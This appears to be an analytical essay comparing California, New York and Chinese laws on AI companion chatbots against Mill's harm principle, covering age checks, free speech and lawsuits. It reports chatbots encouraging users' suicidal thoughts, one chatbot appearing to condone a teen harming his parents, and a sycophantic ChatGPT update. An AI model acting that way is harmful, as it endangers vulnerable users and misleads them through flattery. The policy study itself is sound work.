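California's SB 1119, also called Adam's Law, became law on 10 September 2026. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed S9051B on 28 October. Both laws regulate providers and do not punish children or parents. The table, based on GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) and the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), compares their main rules for users under 18.

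| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | Chatbots able to meet social needs and sustain a relationship | Nearly any generative AI that holds an ongoing conversation |
| Praise | No flattery out of proportion to the context | No flattery or sycophancy |
| Feelings and relationships | No claims to emotion, no romantic interest | No claims to emotion, personal opinions or a personal or professional relationship |
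| Memory | Off by default | No use of health or personal details from earlier sessions |
| Parents | May change time limits, memory and notifications | No power to relax the rules |
| Who can sue | Public prosecutors, harmed children and parents acting for them | The attorney general |
| Largest penalty | $15,000 per affected child for each intentional violation | $25,000 per violation |
| Main rules take effect | July 2027 | January 2027 |

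California also sets a default limit of one hour per session and two hours a day, and requires providers to assess risks to children before releasing a chatbot. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) points out that the law's definition can include general-purpose chatbots. But the law keeps an older exemption for smart speakers that don't sustain relationships or prompt emotional responses, which ZwillGen, the law firm where Eichen and Leong work, describes in its guide to SB 243. The ordinary smart speakers most likely to overhear a visitor may therefore be exempt.

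New York exempts customer-service bots and research or technical tools, provided they can't discuss anything else. In *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, the Business Council of New York State objected that an earlier version would cover tutoring, homework and language-learning tools. Some of these tools could be exempt under the final text if they stick to their subject, but a tutor that can also chat about a bad day at school probably wouldn't be.

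The difference between California's and New York's rules on what parents can allow matters more than the difference in fines. Suppose a mother wants an AI tutor to remember from week to week that her son has dyslexia. In California she can turn on its memory, but New York prohibits the tutor from using what he said about his health in an earlier session, even if she consents. She could let him use her account, as parents could still buy magazines for their children after Ginsberg, but then he would lose the other protections too. New York's rule is hard to reconcile with Pierce's deference to parents unless remembering such details is dangerous in itself.

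The wording of these laws may also cause problems. New York forbids a chatbot to suggest that it is a fictional character who is alive, which, read literally, covers a toy dragon that says it is hungry. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit, asked "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins" (ABC News, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, 2026). California's ban on disproportionate praise is also vague, but it at least lets a tutor say "well done". New York's legislature has gone further on toys, passing a five-year moratorium on toys with AI while a task force studies their effects on development (MultiState, *New York Passes Sweeping AI Legislation Targeting Chatbots and Pricing*).

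Supporters of both laws argued almost entirely from harm to the child who uses the chatbot. California named its law after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 and whose parents blame ChatGPT. The legislators who introduced it said it was necessary because chatbots "have been linked to self-harm and suicide", according to the California State Senate's *A Victory for Children*. In New York, the Assembly sponsor Alex Bores also cited Raine's death, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*. New York's act contains no findings about harm to anyone.

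California's legislators had some evidence about third parties. *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, explains why sycophancy is dangerous by citing the experiments in which flattering AI made people less willing to repair a quarrel. However, those experiments didn't test children.

The final California law protects some outsiders. Providers must take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from encouraging a child to cause "physical or severe emotional harm to others", and from producing a sexual deepfake of another person. The right to sue belongs to "a child who suffers an actual harm" from certain violations, and this clause doesn't require the child to be the user. A girl whose classmate made a deepfake of her could therefore argue that she can sue. An adult victim, such as her teacher, couldn't sue under the law. The limits on selling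 and sharing data refer only to the child user, so they don't clearly protect the visiting cousin.

None of New York's twelve banned features is about encouraging a child to hurt someone else. This omission is consistent with a law based on protecting users, but it would be strange in one meant to prevent harm to third parties.

### Adults at the age check

A provider can't treat children differently without knowing which users are children, so it has to check adults' ages too. An adult who has to scan her face to use a chatbot bears a burden for the sake of someone else's child. She is a third party affected by the rule rather than by the child's conversation.

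California lets a provider avoid checking ages by giving every user the protections meant for children, but that provider then can't offer adults a romantic companion. A provider that does check will usually start with an age range from the phone's operating system or app store, based on what someone entered when setting up the account. The Family Policy Alliance's *California Just Made It Easier for Kids to Lie* (2025) compares relying on this information to letting children into a liquor store because they ticked a box. The comparison fits less well when a parent sets up the phone.

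The signal often isn't available when people use a web browser. Under regulations that California's attorney general proposed in May, providers could estimate those users' ages from their faces, check government identification, or use cryptographic methods that prove only whether somebody is a minor. Eichen and Leong note that asking for a date of birth would not be enough. An adult may therefore face a much more intrusive check when using a chatbot in a browser than in its app.

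New York requires providers to check that a user is an adult before offering any of the twelve features. They must offer more than one method, including at least one that either doesn't use government identification or keeps the user anonymous to the provider. They must also delete the information immediately after the check, unless another law requires them to keep it. These conditions reduce the burden on adults, but adults still have to trust the company that does the checking.

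Suppose a service has 10 million users, of whom one million are children. A face scan recognises 95% of the children and mistakes 2% of the adults for children. It would identify 950,000 children, miss 50,000, and wrongly restrict 180,000 adults until they proved their age another way. About 84% of the people it classed as children would be children. That is far more accurate than the hypothetical violence detector, mainly because children are much more common than people planning attacks. If each check cost an adult the equivalent of $1 in inconvenience and lost privacy, the total for all nine million adults would be $9 million, so the rule would need to be worth more than $9 per child.

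The Supreme Court considered the burden that age checks place on adults in Free Speech Coalition v Paxton (2025). Texas required a website to verify visitors' ages if more than a third of the site's material was sexual and harmful to minors. A trade group for the adult industry argued that the checks would deter adults from seeing material they had a right to see. The Court upheld the law by six votes to three. Justice Clarence Thomas reasoned that a state may keep such material from children, that this power includes requiring age checks, and that the burden on adults was only incidental.

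Justice Elena Kagan agreed in dissent that Texas had a very good reason to protect children. But she thought that because the law burdened adults, the state had to show that no less restrictive law would work as well. Showing an ID card to a shop assistant leaves no record, while a website might keep or leak evidence of what somebody likes to watch. Her concern is stronger for a companion AI, because users may tell it about an illness or an affair, but weaker for users who already pay by credit card under their own name.

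Paxton gives good support to age checks for sexual role-play but much less to age checks for flattery or opinions, because American law doesn't generally let the state keep those from children. In Brown, the video-game case, the Court held that minors have substantial free-speech rights and that the state has no general power to decide which ideas they may encounter.

Providers can also avoid most of California's duties by excluding children, which leaves them only to check ages and publish an explanation of how they do it. In late 2025, Character.AI had already stopped under-18s from having open-ended chats. A teenager who used such a service to practise making friends would lose it, and a count of the harm the law prevents may not include that loss.

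### Are a chatbot's replies protected speech?

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI's developer and Google over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, who had become attached to a chatbot inspired by *Game of Thrones*. Most of her claims concerned harm to him, but she also claimed for loss of filial consortium, a parent's loss of a child's company, according to Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends*. In that claim, she is a third party with an injury of her own.

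The company asked the court to dismiss the case on free-speech grounds. It cited many cases in which courts had rejected similar claims against media companies, including some over suicides. It also argued that the changes Garcia wanted would violate other users' right to receive what the chatbots produce, according to AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct*. On this argument, a remedy for one family would harm the company's other users.

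In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead. She allowed the company to assert its users' rights, much as Oregon's private schools had relied on the rights of parents. But she was "not prepared to hold" that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage", the Free Speech Center reports. In passages quoted by Courthouse News, she wrote that the company had compared chatbots to protected media without explaining why "words strung together by an LLM" (large language model) are speech.

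FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case summary from a free-speech group, criticises Conway's analysis as cursory. Barthold (2026), in *AI and the First Amendment*, argues that AI output is speech and that letting the government decide what an AI may tell people would be worse than protecting it. This case is strongest when it rests on the users, since a teenager who asks a chatbot about contraception or religion has an interest in the answer whether or not the machine has any rights. But that interest doesn't mean every reply deserves protection, and a reply that urges a boy to kill himself has a weak claim to it.

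No higher court reviewed Conway's decision. Google and Character.AI agreed in January 2026 to settle, and the court dismissed the case, giving the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026). The companies also agreed in principle to settle with other families (Nolan, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, 2026). The dispute has since continued in other cases. In October 2026 a widow suing over the Florida State University shooting told a federal court that free speech doesn't shield OpenAI (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

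If courts decide that chatbots' replies are speech, New York's ban on chatbots expressing opinions to minors will be among the hardest rules to defend, because it depends on what the chatbot says. California's limits on notifications and session length should be easier to defend, since they apply whatever the conversation is about. To defend a rule about content, a state would probably need much stronger evidence of harm than California had in Brown, and that evidence doesn't yet exist for harm to siblings, classmates and teachers.

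## Can regulation rest on something other than harm to third parties?

Mill's principle allows coercion only to prevent harm to others. For a rule that restricts a company, those others include its users as well as third parties. If a company harms a woman by deceiving her through its AI companion, a rule against the deception satisfies the principle even if nobody else is affected.

A requirement of harm to third parties is therefore stricter than Mill's or Feinberg's, at least for rules that restrain providers. Under their principles, harm to the user also counts, unless her consent means that the provider hasn't wronged her.

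### When the provider harms the user

Gordon-Tapiero, in *A Liability Framework for AI Companions*, proposes using product-liability law, which makes companies pay for injuries from defective goods. She relies on two kinds of defect. The first is a failure to warn, where a company knows that its companion harms vulnerable users and doesn't tell them. The second is a design defect, which may exist if the company built the companion to maximise engagement and encourage dependence. Courts would gradually work out what counts as defective, while users could still enjoy the benefits of companions. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* reports that the judge in Megan Garcia's case against Character.AI let both kinds of claim go ahead.

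Consent weakens a claim that a company failed to warn users more than a claim that its design was defective. A user who read a clear warning has little basis for saying he wasn't warned, but many American courts don't accept a warning as a substitute for a safer design. In those courts, if a $2 guard would stop a saw from cutting off fingers, the manufacturer can't leave it out and rely on a warning label.

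The comparison with the saw works well for messages that make people feel guilty about logging off, since users lose almost nothing without them. It works less well for warmth or a good memory. Teo, Porsdam Mann and Jurcys (2027), in *The Ethical and Legal Complexities of Regulating Companion AI Chatbots*, point out that a companion needs some human-like qualities to be a companion, and that the benefits and harms of those qualities presumably grow together. Making a companion colder may make it useless to the person who wanted it, whereas a saw with a guard still cuts wood.

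Mill held that consent must be free and undeceived. Someone who signs up for an AI companion may accept the risk of becoming attached to it, but that doesn't mean she has agreed to let the provider use her attachment to manipulate her.

Consent sometimes defeats a user's complaint against the provider. Huntington mentions companions that play a "possessive boyfriend" and imitate an abusive partner. If an adult deliberately chooses one, understands what it will do and can easily leave, Feinberg would struggle to say that the provider has wronged her, so a ban on selling it to her would need another justification.

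### The power to change a companion

In *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction*, Lange (2026) argues that a provider can wrong users who know they are talking to an AI, even if it never releases a harmful update. The provider decides how a companion responds, and can rewrite its personality or replace the model behind it while the conversation continues. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT much more flattering, then reversed it within days. Users had no say in either change, and the chatbot they could complain to had not made the decision.

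Parents have less power over a nanny than whoever controls an AI has over it. They can set her duties and dismiss her, but they can't change her personality while their child keeps talking to her.

Lange first argues that people who deliberately encourage others to rely on them take on obligations. A financial adviser who has spent months winning a client's trust can't excuse himself by saying he never formally promised anything. If he was following his firm's script, the firm has obligations too. Lange then argues that building something that invites expectations it can't meet is a further wrong. An AI companion that remembers a user's troubles and asks about them encourages her to expect commitment, but the companion can't commit itself and the company isn't part of the conversation.

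Lange argues that the problem remains even if users know all this or could find it in the terms of service. Lange's example is the play *Cyrano de Bergerac*, in which Christian woos Roxane with words that Cyrano feeds him. If Roxane knew about the arrangement, nobody would be deceiving her, but she still couldn't hold Christian to words that weren't his. Likewise, Lange thinks users form expectations because of how a companion treats them, whatever they believe about what it is.

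The example shows that an AI companion is still an unusual partner after disclosure, but not that an informed adult can't accept one. People who love a television series know that its writers may kill their favourite character. Lange says that fiction is different because it doesn't build a relationship by responding to each person over months. That may explain why users of AI companions have stronger expectations, but not why adults can't knowingly risk disappointment.

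Feinberg's harm principle covers only acts that both wrong people and set back their interests. Lange's argument therefore fits the principle only where changes actually hurt people, as they did when Replika removed erotic role-play.

Lange accepts that other considerations can outweigh the wrong, and he doesn't call for a ban. He proposes that providers give notice before changing a companion's personality, with a period in which users can opt out, and that an independent reviewer examine updates that affect established relationships. If a companion says it will always be there, the provider should be willing to keep that promise. Users who understood the provider's power would probably welcome most of these duties, which makes them easier to defend than a rule that overrides users' choices. But the notice period would need an exception for urgent repairs. A month's required notice, for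 example, would have delayed OpenAI's withdrawal of the flattering version of ChatGPT.

### When is the choice not voluntary?

Feinberg would let the state stop people from harming themselves when their choice is substantially involuntary, or stop them temporarily to find out whether it is. He thought this was hardly paternalism, because it protects people from choices that aren't really their own.

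Regulation is easiest to justify without appealing to third-party harm when the user is deluded. The California Legislature's *SB 243* (2025), an analysis written for lawmakers, describes a Belgian father of two who was terrified about climate change and came to believe that a chatbot called Eliza was a real person. He offered to sacrifice himself if Eliza would save the planet, and the chatbot encouraged his suicidal thoughts. He died by suicide. A liberal can support intervening here because the man was mistaken about whom he was talking to and what his death could achieve.

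Dependence is a harder case because most attached users aren't deluded. Teo and colleagues write that companions can support autonomy by helping people connect with others and develop their identities, but also describe "emergent vulnerabilities" that arise through the conversations and that nobody could fully identify in advance. A man who signs up out of curiosity in January may find by June that he can't stop, and his original consent is then poor evidence that he is still choosing freely.

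This is a reason to protect users during a relationship as well as at the start. Making it easy to leave, or occasionally reminding users how long they have been talking, can help those who want to stop and barely inconveniences those who don't. Economists would recommend similar measures for an internality.

Wanting something very much doesn't make a choice involuntary. People who stay up too late reading novels, or couples who rearrange their lives around each other, can still be choosing freely. If officials treat attachment to a chatbot as proof that the user isn't choosing freely, they are practising hard paternalism, even if they call it soft. They need evidence beyond attachment or hours of use, such as repeated failed attempts to stop or false beliefs that the chatbot has encouraged.

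### The state's interest in good relationships

Huntington bases her case for regulating companion AI on family law, which decides who counts as a spouse or parent, divides property at divorce and protects victims of domestic violence. She finds that these rules aim to reduce abuse and neglect, and also to encourage strong relationships, because people who grow up with them tend to be healthier, more likely to have jobs and better able to take part in self-government.

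The harm principle already allows the state to prevent domestic abuse, since a violent husband harms his wife. The same reasoning supports regulating AI providers that harm their users. Only a minority of American states explicitly regulate emotional abuse between partners, partly because it is hard to define and prove, and because people may make false accusations. Huntington thinks some of these worries are smaller for companion chatbots, because providers appear to keep records of what the chatbots say and the rules would constrain companies rather than families.

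Encouraging good relationships is a separate reason to regulate. It could justify discouraging AI companions that harm nobody but draw people away from each other, and promoting companions that help. Huntington notes that New York State distributes free AI companions to older people, with a $700,000 line in the state budget.

If the state may coerce people whenever their relationships affect their health or productivity, very little of private life is protected. Mill thought society could bear the lost productivity for the sake of freedom.

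Huntington doesn't go nearly that far. She says family law respects people's choice of family, so it offers incentives to marry or have children but doesn't penalise people who do neither. For adults who use companion AI, she suggests lighter measures may be appropriate, such as warning labels or a message about crisis services if a user mentions self-harm. She would reserve stricter measures for minors.

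Preferring incentives avoids most of the conflict with Mill, because his principle limits coercion and a subsidised dance class doesn't force anyone to dance. But incentives can also work as penalties. A tax break for married couples leaves single people paying a larger share, and a tax meant to deter people from using companion AI would face Mill's objection to taxes meant to deter drinking. Subsidies for places to meet avoid most of this problem.

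### May the state promote a better way to live?

Huntington supports her argument with measurable benefits, such as health and employment, and advises campaigners to avoid ideological disputes. Perfectionists such as Joseph Raz go further, holding that the state may promote some ways of living because they are better, even if they don't make anyone healthier or more productive.

A perfectionist might say that friendship is valuable partly because a friend can refuse you, be hurt by you and forgive you. An AI companion that always gives way offers comfort but can do none of these things. On this view, the state has a reason to steer people towards human friends even if those people are happy with their AI companions and neglect nobody. Governments already make such judgements when they subsidise orchestras but not slot machines.

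Liberals such as Ronald Dworkin and John Rawls replied that the state should be neutral between different ideas of the good life, at least when it uses its power over fundamental matters. Reasonable people disagree about religion, sex and solitude, and a state that bases a law on one group's answer fails to treat the others as equals. A neutral state could not ban AI romance on the grounds that it is second-rate love, but it could still require an easy way to end a conversation, because people with very different ideals can accept the reason for that rule.

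Even a perfectionist has reasons to hesitate over banning AI companions. Without a companion, a user may be alone rather than with friends, and someone who uses one to regain the confidence to meet people may be living better because of it. If coercion damages autonomy, as Raz thinks, it is also a poor way to help people live well. Perfectionism therefore supports public funding for choirs and sports clubs much more strongly than restrictions on adults who use chatbots at home.

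### California's SB 243

SB 243 does not restrict whom or what adults may love. Under the enacted text, *Companion chatbots* (California Legislature, 2025), a provider must tell an adult that a companion is artificial only if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled into thinking it human. It must also have a protocol to prevent the companion from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. From July 2027, the provider must report the number of referrals each year.

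The disclosure rule protects users from deception by the provider, so it fits the harm principle. Once the user knows the companion is a machine, the law doesn't interfere with the romance. Preventing a chatbot from encouraging suicide also stops the provider from harming the user. The referral is a very mild form of soft paternalism, since the user is free to ignore it.

SB 243 has little to do with harm to third parties. The analysis for lawmakers describes a Texas teenager whose parents tried to limit his use of a chatbot. The chatbot reportedly told him that it was sometimes not surprised to read about children killing abusive parents. But the law does not require providers to prevent violence against other people. It lets any "person who suffers injury in fact" from a violation sue, and does not say that the person must be the user. The widow of a user who died by suicide might therefore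 argue that she can sue if the provider had no suicide-prevention protocol.

According to the same analysis, the bill was meant to address emotional manipulation, including messages like "I miss you" to inactive users. The final law doesn't ban those messages. An early version would have restricted unpredictable rewards that keep users engaged. *价值嵌入与程序防御* (辛, 2026), a comparison of Chinese and American rules, reports that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, objected that there was too little evidence of addiction to justify government intervention. Legislators removed the restriction. They later dropped outside audits and the reminders every three hours for adults, and one advocacy group, the Tech Oversight Project, withdrew its support.

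Nearly any liberal could accept the remaining duties to adults. That may have helped the duties pass, but pressure from the technology industry is at least as good an explanation.

### China's interim measures

In April 2026, China's internet regulator and four other government departments issued rules for AI services that offer sustained emotional interaction (Jiang, 2026, *Top cyberspace regulator to regulate AI services that offer emotional interaction*). The rules took effect on 15 July. Their stated aims are to promote the industry's sound development, safeguard national security and public interests, and protect the rights of citizens and organisations, according to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Rolls Out Interim Regulations on AI Human-Like Interaction Services* (2026).

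The measures overlap with SB 243 but cover much more of the relationship. The table compares the main rules for adults and gives the best reason for each.

| Subject | California | China | Best reason for the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure that it is an AI | If a reasonable person would be misled | For all users | Preventing deception by the provider |
| Suicide risk | Content controls and referral to a crisis service | Help, and contact with a guardian or emergency contact | Soft paternalism, and preventing harm by the provider |
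| Dependence | No rule | No inducing dependence; a reminder after two hours | Preventing manipulation, and soft paternalism |
| Ending a conversation | No rule | The provider must stop promptly when asked | Preventing manipulation |
| Replacing human company | No rule | Providers may not make this a goal of the service | The state's interest in relationships, or perfectionism |

The laws differ most in the last row. Suppose a man of 50 with no family understands exactly what an AI companion is and wants one instead of human company. California's law does not interfere with his choice. China allows him to use a companion but prohibits providers from aiming to give him a substitute for social life. Since nobody has deceived him and his choice is voluntary, only a view about the value of human relationships can explain the rule in his case.

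The measures also forbid providers from flattering users excessively and inducing dependence in ways that harm their "real interpersonal relationships". This could help a neglected wife, but the rule presents the damage mainly as a loss to the user. *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*, by 段, 王 and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese law firm Han Kun, describes the regulators' concern as the possible spillover effects of human-like AI on psychology, behaviour and social relationships. "Spillover" here includes effects on the users themselves.

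辛, a researcher at Fudan University in Shanghai, argues that American laws leave intimacy to individuals' rational choice, while China's rules treat people as members of social networks whose vulnerability the state should help to offset. The study mainly compares SB 243 and an earlier New York law with a December 2025 draft of China's measures. The contrast fits the rule about replacing human company but overstates the difference between the American laws and China's measures as a whole. The measures' provision for an easy exit protects individual choice, and the final version dropped a proposed ban on simulating older users' relatives and encourages AI companionship for older people. In Legal Affairs Reference's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026), the same researcher says China will have to keep working on how to balance users' autonomy with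 their protection.

The measures ban providers from offering minors virtual partners or virtual relatives, such as a simulated grandmother. The December draft would have allowed emotional companionship with a guardian's consent. Mill's principle doesn't cover children, so the ban doesn't need a perfectionist defence. But like some of New York's rules for children, it leaves parents no choice.

Other parts of the measures have no liberal justification. They prohibit content that conflicts with "core socialist values" or promotes "historical nihilism", a term Chinese officials use for unwelcome accounts of the Communist Party's past. These prohibitions should worry perfectionists as well as defenders of neutrality. If a state is allowed to promote good relationships, its officials have to decide which relationships are good, and they may also have firm views about which opinions are good.

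### Can companies claim Mill's liberty?

A company can't simply claim Mill's argument for itself. He held that the individual is sovereign over "his own body and mind", and a company has neither. One of his main reasons for protecting liberty was that people develop their characters by choosing for themselves. A corporation's choice between two engagement strategies doesn't develop anyone's character in the sense he meant. Mill also treated trade as a social act rather than self-regarding conduct.

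The people in a company do have this kind of liberty. Suppose a programmer writes an AI companion in her spare time and gives it to a friend who understands how it works. Mill's protection covers adults who act together with each other's consent, so both can claim it. If she then sells the program to a million strangers, her claim to liberty becomes weaker, though theirs does not. She doesn't know how well they understand the product, and she may earn more from the ones who can't stop using it.

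A company can also argue on behalf of its users, as Character.AI did in court. The argument is only as strong as the users' own interests, so it works much better against a ban on romantic companions than against a ban on guilt-inducing messages. Mill's principle doesn't protect the revenue a company might lose without those messages.

Companies can object to bad laws without relying on Mill. TechNet and other trade groups complained that SB 243's definition of a companion was too vague. They asked whether a chatbot that helps someone practise for a job interview is meeting "a user's social needs". The question is fair because anyone subject to a law should be able to tell what it requires. American courts may also give companies free-speech rights for reasons unrelated to the harm principle. But a provider that says a rule violates the harm principle should be able to name the people whose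 liberty the rule restricts.
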